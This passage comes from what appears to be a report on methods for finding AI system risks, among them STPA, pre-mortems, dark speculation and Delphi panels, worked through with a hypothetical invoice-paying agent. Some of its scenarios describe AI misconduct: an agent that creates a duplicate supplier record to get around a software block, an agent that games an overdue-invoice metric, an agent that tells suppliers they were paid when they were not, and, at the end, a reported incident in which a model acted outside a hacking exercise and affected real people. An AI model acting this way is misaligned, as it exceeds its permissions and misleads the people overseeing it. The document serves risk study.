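Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Beyond the ML Model*, the analyst lists what each component or step has to do, how it could fail, the cause and effect of each failure, and how anyone would notice it. The analyst then scores each failure's severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. Touzet and colleagues call this approach forward-chaining, because the reasoning runs from a failure to its effects.

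Multiplying the scores for severity, occurrence and detection can rank a rare, severe failure below a mild, frequent one. A failure with the worst severity (10), the lowest occurrence (1) and a detection score of 6 comes to 60, while a mild failure (3) that happens often (8) and is fairly easy to spot (3) comes to 72. An organisation looking for outlier risks can sort the same list by severity instead.

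*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to failures that begin in data, tools, staff procedures or governance as well as in the model. One of its examples is a change in how a tool or database arranges its data. If the new accounting software puts supplier numbers in a different column, the agent may write to the wrong records even though neither program has a bug.

That example is already difficult for the method, which examines one part at a time. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) draws on 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 software repositories, analyses 385 faults closely, and finds that failures rarely stay inside one component. An FMEA sheet can list every step of such a failure on separate rows without anyone noticing that the steps are connected.

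A fishbone diagram works backwards from a harm, drawn as the head, to its possible causes, drawn as the bones. The team finds these causes by repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" Suppose the harm is that hundreds of suppliers go unpaid and the company cannot recover the money. The money might have gone to the wrong accounts because the agent rewrote the records in one run. Perhaps it could do so because someone gave it permission to correct postal addresses and the software has a single permission for the whole record, a problem finance could fix the same afternoon.

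Fishbone analysis starts from a harm the team has already thought of, so it is best at finding unfamiliar causes of known harms. Koessler and Schuett recommend it for its simplicity but, according to Ziosi and colleagues, also caution that it is poorly suited to non-linear interactions, such as companies racing each other to release products.

### Unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding harm that can occur while every part works. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed the theory behind it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her view that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

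Mylius describes four stages. Analysts first name the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The invoice company might permanently lose money, lose suppliers, or lose the ability to pay anyone. One hazard is that a payment owed to one supplier is about to go to another's account.

Next they draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The finance manager instructs the agent and can suspend it. The agent edits records and schedules payments, which the bank then makes. The bank's confirmations appear on the manager's dashboard, and suppliers' complaints arrive in the mailbox.

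In the third stage they ask four questions about each command, or control action.

| Question | The agent changes bank details | The manager suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What if it does not happen? | A supplier moves bank and the old account stays on file | Payments go astray and the agent keeps running |
| What if it happens and causes harm? | The agent overwrites correct details | The agent stops in the middle of a run and repeats payments on restart |
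| What if the timing or order is wrong? | The account changes after a person has approved the payment | The manager acts only after a second payment run |
| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | The agent stops halfway through a batch, leaving old and new details mixed | The agent stays off for a week and urgent bills go unpaid |

The last stage looks for reasons why the manager might leave the agent running while payments go astray. The dashboard counts payments that the bank has accepted, and the bank has accepted all of them. Unpaid suppliers complain to a mailbox that the agent handles, and the agent checks its records and replies that the money has been sent.

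The HAZOP found the bulk overwriting, and the STPA showed that it could continue for weeks because the company's only warning passes through the system that made the mistake. Such outliers are hard to find by inspecting individual parts, because the dashboard, the mailbox and the bank all work as designed.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent much like this one. Their agent manages a calendar with three tools, which list events, update events and send email. The team lists everyone the agent affects, asks what each person values, and defines a loss for each value. For example, a user who values privacy could lose it if the agent moves a meeting to make room for a clinic appointment and tells colleagues why. The harm comes from using the tools in sequence, since each is harmless alone.

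They then turn the findings into rules that software outside the agent would enforce. An automated checker quickly found leaks in a formal model of the system without the rules, but found none within the bounds it searched once the rules were added. They had not yet built the software to enforce such rules in a working agent. The invoice company could still use the idea by adding a rule that prevents any run from changing more than five suppliers' bank details until a person has checked the changes.

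### A probabilistic framework for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, combine a taxonomy, the tracing of causes and rough estimates in one framework. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to follow chains of events to an accident and judge how likely each chain is. The version for AI starts from a catalogue of system aspects in four groups:

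- capabilities, such as planning or writing code;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or cybersecurity;
- affordances, the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
- impact domains, the parts of individual life, society and the natural world where harm could land.

Each group branches down to individual hazards, and assessors add others that fit their own system.

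Assessors first treat each aspect as a bottleneck. They imagine it at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed and look for new harms. For example, they might suppose that the invoice agent can edit every supplier record at once but is otherwise unchanged. They look for harms of incompetence and for harms of competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence, and they think assessors often overlook mixtures of the two. The backlog hazard is a mixture, because the agent is skilled enough to write a working program in seconds but does not notice that the lists no longer match. As an optional step, assessors consider pairs of aspects together.

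Assessors trace how each hazard could lead to harm. Working forward, they might find that permission to edit records could lead to wrong account details, then to a misdirected payment run, and then to small suppliers being unable to pay wages. Working backward, they start with a supplier's insolvency and ask what would have to happen first. It might take several weeks without payment, which leads back to the unanswered complaints. They also consider what could make a harm grow along the way, such as many organisations using similar models.

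Each scenario then receives one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood bands. The most likely band covers odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10, and the least likely lies beyond 1 in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands because exact figures for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. To choose a band, assessors split the scenario into steps:

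P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If each of the three steps has a probability of one in ten, the scenario has a probability of one in a thousand. Errors multiply too, so assessors who put every step at a third of its true probability will underestimate the scenario by a factor of 27.

The framework has two rules that help keep outlier risks from being overlooked. The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects instead of an average, and if assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest estimate stands. This may exaggerate some risks, but it prevents a majority from outvoting assessors who give an unusual risk a high rating.

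The severity scale suits developers better than the invoice company, whose bankruptcy would rank very low on a scale that ends in global catastrophe. The company could use the catalogue and the tracing but write its own scale. Specialists from high-consequence fields reviewed the framework and liked how it splits scenarios and its two-way tracing, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. The accompanying spreadsheet was an early test version, and expert approval is weak evidence that assessors using it will find more hazards.

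### Trials on AI systems

The most useful figures come from Rismani and colleagues, who ran three FMEAs and three STPAs on image generators. The analyses covered preparing training data, combining several models in a product, and an artist's use of the result. To gather information, the team held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such systems. The lead researcher then spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

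The FMEAs produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes for the three subjects, and the STPAs produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Both totals are 47, at a rate of roughly one entry every 40 minutes. Some entries were new to the researchers. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. Only STPA found problems between teams, such as ethics staff sending their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use.

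The trial shows that people without a decade of safety engineering experience or detailed knowledge of the model can produce a long and varied list of hazards in a few days. It is much weaker evidence about outlier risks, because many entries were routine, such as slow image generation, and nobody knows how many hazards both methods missed. The same researcher also led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to another.

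Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The incidents were real, which makes the pilot a better test, but the engineers made this judgement in hindsight and the service was not a general-purpose AI model. Mylius also applied STPA on paper to an AI agent working inside an AI company and concluded that the method can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but no second team analysed the same case without STPA for comparison.

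Other studies mostly tested whether people can use the methods. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports three case studies of an STPA guideline for AI and a pilot with graduate students, which helped improve the guideline. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) records how 30 industry practitioners first reacted to FMEA and STPA, so it measures opinion rather than hazards found.

Language models could reduce the labour. Hong and colleagues propose having a language model carry out parts of an STPA while people check the critical steps. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, finds that language models speed up the drafting of an FMEA and suggest new failures, but score them inconsistently. These tools can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to a hazard-analysis tool of this kind and found, among other hazards,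 that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

### Hazards outside the diagram

All these procedures depend on the analysts' initial description of the system, and Rismani and colleagues concede that an inadequate description spoils the results. An AI agent makes this problem worse because it can add steps that the description leaves out. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI systems can generate failure paths that standard event diagrams do not contain. For example, if the accounting software refuses to let the invoice agent change a supplier's record, the agent might create a second record for the same supplier. Analysts would not have applied guide words to "create a duplicate supplier" because that was never one of the agent's tasks.

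These methods also handle gradual, non-linear change poorly, as when two firms' agents negotiate by email and drift into terms that neither firm wants. In a HAZOP, analysts consider one deviation at a time, and no single email deviates much from the one before. An STPA diagram can include the other firm's agent and may show that nobody reviews the terms as a whole, but it does not predict where hundreds of replies will lead.

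The difficulty grows with the number of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that agents already combine unpredictable models with decisions whose effects compound, and that this becomes more pronounced when several agents interact without a central decision-maker. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Wisakanto and colleagues advise against checking every larger combination, and suggest that assessors draw on known threats and ones they imagine themselves.

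A finished worksheet also looks complete, so a manager who sees 280 filled cells may reasonably assume that the team has covered everything. The mechanics who overlooked missing branches in a fault tree made the same mistake with a much smaller diagram. Analysts can at least note at the top of the worksheet what they left out, such as the model's training or the suppliers' own software.

### With one day or one month

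Koessler and Schuett advise companies to combine several techniques. In one day, the invoice company could gather someone from finance, someone from procurement and whoever connected the agent to its tools. They might spend two hours on SWIFT for the whole system, then run a HAZOP on the three actions that are hardest to undo: changing bank details, releasing payments and sending emails. Applying seven guide words to four attributes of each action gives 84 questions, which would take a little over four hours. They could spend the last hour on the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, leaving these until the end because people who start from a list may not think far beyond it.

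In a month, two people could carry out an STPA of payments, supplier records and correspondence. Based on the times that Rismani and colleagues report, a first pass over all three would take 30 to 36 hours. The pair would first need to spend several days interviewing staff about how they really use the agent, since some facts, such as that nobody reads the mailbox, may not be in the official procedure. They could spend the remaining time tracing causes and running a HAZOP on any step that the interviews added.

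A developer would need to spend its month differently, because it cannot know every tool that customers will connect to its model. It can start with the aspect catalogue, which doesn't require that knowledge, and can also apply STPA to its own release process. Touzet and colleagues sketch a case in which an automated check approves a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions and the human override comes too late.

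Both kinds of organisation should keep their diagrams and worksheets so that analysts can ask the same questions about the next version of the model.

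## Finding risks by writing scenarios and consulting experts

Methods that examine a system part by part miss risks that lie outside the analysts' diagram. People can instead imagine a disaster first and then explain how it happened, using any cause they can think of. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) suggests that practitioners often fail to anticipate harms because of what Arthur C. Clarke called "failures of imagination". This is a conjecture, but it fits the idea that people treat an outcome as nearly impossible when they cannot think of a path to it. Organisations use pre-mortems, workshops, war games and expert panels to help people think of more paths.

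### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, the people who know a plan imagine that it has already failed and explain why. The invoice company could hold one in an hour. The chair tells the group that a year has passed and the agent has bankrupted the company. Everyone spends ten minutes writing down reasons on their own. They read them out one at a time until nobody has any left, and the chair adds the new ones to the risk register. Nobody has to argue that the failure is likely, because the exercise starts from the assumption that it has happened. An employee who would otherwise keep quiet about the bank-details scenario can raise it without seeming to attack a colleague's project.

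The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. In one session he describes, an executive suggested that a project had failed because the team ran out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. In another case, it emerged that developers had built a useful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Both anecdotes come from an advocate of the method, and in both somebody in the organisation already had the information. Drawing out such information is still valuable, because a risk known to only one employee will be missing from the risk register until that employee mentions it.

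Klein also wrote that research from 1989 found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their study cannot show that the reasons were correct. The figure still appears in studies such as *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, which was conducted at an American health centre.

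There is better evidence that pre-mortems reduce confidence. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. *Improving Planning*, a thesis that tested the method on teams of Army cadets and in the laboratory, reports that pre-mortems can also help people think of more reasons for failure. A less confident team may well keep searching longer. But neither a drop in confidence nor a longer list shows that the team found a severe risk it would otherwise have missed.

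The health-centre researchers used a written version. Staff reviewed a draft procedure for helping patients quit tobacco, imagined it had failed at their clinic, and exchanged explanations in writing before proposing remedies. Writing explanations down first suits outlier risks because the first person to speak can't then steer the whole group towards one story.

Pre-mortems probably work least well on the strangest failures. *Tackling upcoming projects*, an experiment on a related team exercise, warns that people may struggle to imagine obstacles in a project entirely unknown to them. The chair of the invoice meeting could run a second round that bans every reason given in the first. Asking each person for one cause within the company's control would also help, since people are more comfortable blaming the developer or bad luck.

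### Scenario workshops and war games

A scenario workshop takes longer and covers a more distant future. Participants choose a few conditions that could change, combine them, and write out what would follow. The invoice company might vary how much its agent can spend without approval and how many suppliers use their own agents. If both increase, the company's agent and a supplier's agent could settle prices that no person reads, a risk that nobody would find by examining today's system.

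Stories from a workshop are often too vague to check, so some organisers bring in forecasters. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a two-day workshop in 2023 where professional forecasters and subject experts used scenarios to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for linked forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about a larger question. For the invoice company, a useful question might be whether the agent will change more than 50 bank accounts in a single run before June. If it does, bulk misdirected payments become more likely, and the company learns this before losing any money.

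In a war game, people play opposing roles and an umpire decides what happens after each move. One employee could play the agent, with its list of tools and an instruction to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. Others could play a supplier and the finance manager. The employee playing the agent might notice that an invoice stops being overdue if the supplier agrees to a later date, and start offering higher prices in exchange for delays. The dashboard would show fewer overdue invoices while the company took on expensive obligations. A single author might miss this, because it arises from one player pursuing a goal and another accepting the offer. However, a person playing an AI agent still thinks like a person, and may not reproduce the odd behaviour that training can cause.

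There is little evidence that war games reveal new risks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites exercises by the research organisation RAND on losing control of AI. RAND concluded from them that governments lack a common framework for analysing and responding to such events. This finding about preparedness is useful, but it concerns a danger that RAND had chosen in advance. Nobody involved compared the players' ideas with those of a similar group in an ordinary meeting.

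A war game can also give false reassurance. In a 2024 RAND study, teams playing hostile groups planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues, who proposed sorting events into observed, imagined and unimagined, ask whether the same teams would later have found other ways to use such models. Today's models are also far more capable than the ones those teams had.

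### Dark speculation

Workshops and war games produce stories, but an organisation also needs some idea of how much each one matters. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process called dark speculation, in which one group writes detailed accounts of catastrophes and another group prices them. Each new account moves an event from the unimagined category to the imagined one. The process has six steps:

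1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government office, writes one narrative of a catastrophe.
2. A separate community of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined events.
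5. It publishes the narrative and the revised estimate.
6. It writes another narrative and the cycle repeats.

The narrative must be a connected chain of events that specifies who or what acts at each point (a person, a machine or nature), what they do and in what circumstances, without skipping an important step. Carpenter and colleagues especially value stories with a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the loss. The HAZOP of the invoice agent produced such a story, in which a misaligned list gives hundreds of suppliers one another's account numbers. The turning point is the hour before the payment run, when anyone comparing twenty names with twenty account numbers would have noticed the error. A reader can adopt that comparison as a precaution even if nobody agrees on a probability.

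Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Somebody who has spent two weeks on a story about the agent emptying the company's accounts may come to believe it, whereas an underwriter can ask about the bank's daily transfer limit and assign a probability close to zero. An inflated estimate does the most damage in the early rounds, when there are few others to average it with. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can cause a false alarm that a company without it would have avoided.

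Other specialists want scenario writing and risk estimation to be more closely combined. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as the "tight integration" of the two. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that when organisations do them separately, analysts estimate whatever they have data on and scenario writers produce stories with no usable probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build the estimates into the scenario by estimating how often somebody starts the chain of events, how likely it is to be completed and how much harm results, and then how much AI changes each figure.

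The two positions are closer than they look. Dark speculation gives the two jobs to different people, but the underwriters must still estimate the risk in the story they are given, rather than in whatever they have data on. The invoice company could let its underwriters send the writers written questions about how a step would work, but forbid the writers to suggest numbers.

### The terrorism-insurance exercise

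Dark speculation is modelled on the annual data request under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the source of the hypothetical Atlanta bomb. Each year, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit explain, a Treasury office writes and publishes one attack scenario. Insurers estimate what the attack would cost them and how they and the government would split the bill. A contractor then combines the answers and removes the companies' names. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond. The whole insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

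In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and claims for injured workers. The exact place and time make this manageable, because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the affected area and how many people would be at work. Estimated losses in one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, were more than $240 billion.

The exercise shows that hundreds of companies can estimate the cost of an event none of them has experienced. However, the companies estimate only losses, not probabilities, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of what underwriters do in dark speculation. The attacks haven't happened, so nobody can compare the loss estimates with a real outcome, although the Treasury compares them with estimates from the states.

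Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit want a similar exercise for AI, though they concede that AI catastrophes could spread much further than a bomb in one city. The problem is more manageable for a single company. Procurement and software staff could write the scenario, and the treasurer, an auditor and the company's insurance broker could estimate its financial cost without the writers present.

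### The arithmetic of a loss that has never happened

To show what speculation adds, Carpenter and colleagues use a jump process, a model in which losses arrive as occasional sudden drops. They write the financial position as

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

Here αt is a steady trend, σw(t) is ordinary random fluctuation, and the bracket is the total loss from the simpler insurance formula. For the invoice company, the first two terms cover the usual drift and noise in its costs, including duplicate payments and misread amounts. Dark speculation deals only with the jumps in the bracket.

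The expected yearly loss from one kind of jump is λ × ξ, where λ is the average number of times it happens a year and ξ is the average loss each time. For rare events, λ is almost equal to the yearly probability. Suppose the underwriters price two scenarios. In one, the agent sends a month's payments (200,000 invoices averaging $2,000 each) to the wrong accounts, and the company recovers none of the $400 million. In the other, the agent's emails commit the company to years of purchases at ruinous prices.

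| Scenario | Probability per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk misdirected payments | 0.5% | $400 million | $2 million |
| Ruinous contracts agreed by email | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Total | | | $3 million |

An analyst who relies on the company's own records estimates λ as the number of past events divided by the years of observation. After two years without either disaster, the estimate is 0 ÷ 2 = 0, so the expected loss is also zero.

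Few analysts ignore imagined risks completely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore use π for the share of the imagined risk that an analyst would pick up without a formal exercise. The analyst's error, compared with the underwriters' estimate, is then (π − 1) × λ × ξ. If the analyst picks up a fifth of the risk from casual conversation in the finance department, their estimate is $0.6 million, which is $2.4 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues also show that if people gradually become better at noticing such risks on their own, a formal exercise is most valuable in its early rounds. They recommend continuing as long as the next round is worth more than it costs.

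These two scenarios cost the company an average of $3 million a year, but it loses nothing in about 994 years out of 1,000 and at least $400 million in each of the others. The variance of the yearly loss from each scenario is λ × (s² + ξ²), where s is the standard deviation of the loss when the event happens. If both losses are fixed amounts, s is zero and the standard deviation of the combined yearly loss is about $42 million, or 14 times the average. The contracts scenario accounts for a third of the expected loss but more than half of the variance.

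### What the result depends on

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate expected losses, but they compare the analyst's figure with the underwriters' estimate rather than with the true expected losses. They also assume that this analyst cannot estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters can. The result follows almost automatically from these assumptions, because adding up only some of the losses gives a smaller total than adding up all of them.

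Speculation brings a real company closer to the truth only if the underwriters' errors are small enough. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses cancel out on average. Suppose instead that the true probability of bulk misdirected payments is 0.5%, but the underwriters hear an impressive story and choose 5%. They price the risk at $20 million a year, which is $18 million too high. An analyst who ignored the risk would be only $2 million too low. An estimate is more accurate than zero only if it is less than twice the true figure, and estimates for unprecedented events can easily exceed that. The company would still learn from the story where to put a check, so the exercise could be worthwhile even when its figures are poor.

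The model also assumes that once someone has imagined an event, nobody forgets it, and that the writers record it in enough detail to price. This assumption fails in an ordinary company whenever the only person who understood a scenario leaves. The model treats catastrophes as independent and occurring at a steady rate, but real attacks may cluster after somebody discovers a new weakness. Carpenter and colleagues say the model can be adjusted for related risks.

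The agency will miss some events however many rounds it runs. Writers tend to produce variations on stories they already know, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest using varied teams to reduce this bias. They also worry that a long list of priced scenarios could make people overconfident about the risks it leaves out. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might choose harmful actions that nobody had written about, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

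They have not tested the process on AI risks, and they write that trying it is the best way to find out whether it has little value.

### Delphi panels and the 272-expert study

The invoice company could consult others besides its own underwriters, for example through a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds, they see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor or the head of finance.

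A panel can find risks if the organisers ask it an open question in the first round, such as how the invoice agent could cost the company more than $100 million. They then merge the replies into a list, which the panel rates in later rounds. If the organisers write the list themselves, the panel can only rate the risks already on it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and 214 of them completed three rounds of consultation between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from 24 categories in MIT's AI Risk Repository, so between 34 and 163 people rated each category. For each one, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million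 deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments add no further AI-specific precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. With "pragmatic" precautions, five categories stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

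If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that a catastrophe is probable, because they did not ask about the combined risk and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon fits the two highest-rated categories.

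The financial threshold may also be less extreme than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion during pilot tests because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert who added up five years of growing fraud losses might reach $100 billion without imagining any single disaster.

The study helps compare 24 known categories, but it could not add a new one. Its categories are as broad as the repository they come from, so an organisation still has to find its own specific failures.

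Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to pick three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks outside their own field that stood out to them, or cared about something the severity scale left out. The company should therefore ask its panel about severity and general worry separately, and look into any large difference between the answers.

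### How far to trust the probabilities

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. Their participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far stricter definition of catastrophe that included 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. For the invoice company, a factor of ten in either direction would turn the $3 million figure into a range of $300,000 to $30 million.

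Irrelevant numbers can also influence estimates. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This effect, called anchoring, is a problem for Delphi panels because members see the group's earlier answers before they revise their own. If they converge, they may have learned from each other's reasons or merely moved towards the first average. The invoice company should collect everyone's estimates privately before showing anyone a figure.

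Detail can make a scenario more believable while making it less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

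Dark speculation depends on detailed stories, so it is prone to this error. Underwriters need the detail to estimate the loss, but the chance of a bomb on a particular corner at eleven on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. They should estimate the probability of the whole class of events that the story represents. For the invoice company, the 0.5% should cover every way the agent could misdirect a month's payments, not only a backlog of 600 requests and a list that slips by one line.

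Imagining a sequence of events can also make people too optimistic. The study *Backward planning* explains that people often predict when they will finish a task by picturing the steps of their plan, and so underestimate how long it will take. A project manager who has just described a smooth launch of the agent is probably the wrong person to estimate how often it will fail.

Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of forecasting on general questions. A company that consults only one of the two groups may get an estimate that depends mostly on whom it asked.

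More discussion may not settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the institute brought together 11 people sceptical of an AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about one. The two groups spent eight weeks on the question and still disagreed strongly at the end.

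Telling good forecasters of rare events from bad ones also takes a very long record. Suppose a forecaster gives 200 independent events a 0.5% chance each, but the true chance of each is 0.1%. There is about an 82% chance that none of the events will happen. That would not show that the forecaster was wrong, because there would be about a 37% chance of the same result if the forecast were right.

### AI systems as scenario writers and forecasters

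Carpenter and colleagues expect people, AI systems and mixed teams to write narratives. A language model can quickly write a hundred failure stories, and one that has read the company's procedures could connect the mailbox, the payment schedule and the dashboard in ways that nobody in a single department would. But stories from one model may be variations on a few plots common in its training data. To get more variety, the company could use models from several developers and tell each to avoid everything already on the register.

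AI systems can also make forecasts. Jackson and colleagues write that these systems may match or exceed people at some forecasting tasks, but that benchmarks comparing the two have not yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

Even strong forecasters may not look for surprises. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* examined the written reasoning behind forecasts on 1,367 questions. Pre-mortem reasoning, in which an agent lists ways its own forecast could be wrong, was prominent in 38% of the best agent's forecasts, compared with 4% to 10% for agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Wildcards", events outside any trend, were prominent in only 2.9% of the best agent's forecasts and less than 1% of the others'. The best agent was FutureSearch's own, and newer models have since replaced those behind the other three.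 FutureSearch doesn't know whether this kind of reasoning caused the better forecasts, but a company can still instruct a model to carry out a pre-mortem and search for wildcards before it gives a number.

Some researchers use language models as the experts on a panel. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the models' risk estimates were coherent and correlated closely with those of human experts, but nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms. They also raise a concern about circularity, since the system that provides the estimate may share its design with the system being assessed. If the invoice company uses its rented model to estimate how likely that model is to misdirect payments, any blind spot in the model could affect both the payments and the estimate.

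### Disputes among risk modellers

Jackson and colleagues based their September 2026 paper partly on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper is mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but several of the disputes apply equally to the invoice company.

Nobody at the workshop had an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Since every set leaves something out, many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. The company's $3 million figure is the sum of two scenarios, and adding a third would raise it. Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound good enough for comparing precautions, but not for declaring a system safe.

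Participants also disagreed about how much detail a risk model needs. A detailed model can represent how one step affects another, but the data it requires usually do not exist, and small changes in the guesses that replace them can produce large changes in the result. A simpler model may leave out an important connection between steps. Most current models treat the steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of overwriting bank details and a 10% chance of dismissing suppliers' complaints. The chance of both is 1% if the two are independent, but 10% if the same faulty update causes both.

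It remained unclear whether superforecasters can usefully estimate technical risks. Some participants distrusted simulated experts as new and unproven, but there was also strong interest in testing them, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biology are scarce and expensive.

The hardest dispute was over validation. A flood modeller can compare predictions with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of modelling them. The workshop produced only partial answers, such as testing single steps in experiments and checking whether a conclusion holds when the guesses change. To test a single step, the company could run the agent on a copy of the supplier records with a misaligned list and see whether anyone notices. It could also halve the estimated probability of bulk misdirected payments and check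 whether their expected loss still exceeds that of the contracts scenario. At the halved probability, 0.25% a year, the expected losses are equal at $1 million each, so their ranking depends on a guess that nobody can defend to within a factor of two.

The participants agreed more about using several models with different assumptions and revising them when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. They did not settle how often to revise them. For the company, a new version of the rented model would be an obvious reason to give the underwriters the old stories again and ask the writers for new ones.

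## Testing models for rare and unexpected behaviour

Running the invoice agent on a copy of the supplier records with a misaligned list tests a failure that somebody has already described. A benchmark does the same on a larger scale. Its designers choose a behaviour, write tasks that should trigger it and decide what counts as a pass. If the model does something strange but still reaches a correct answer, its score usually stays the same.

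In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. A scoring rule that checks only whether the model retrieved the data would not distinguish those nine runs from the other 34, so somebody also has to review what the model did.

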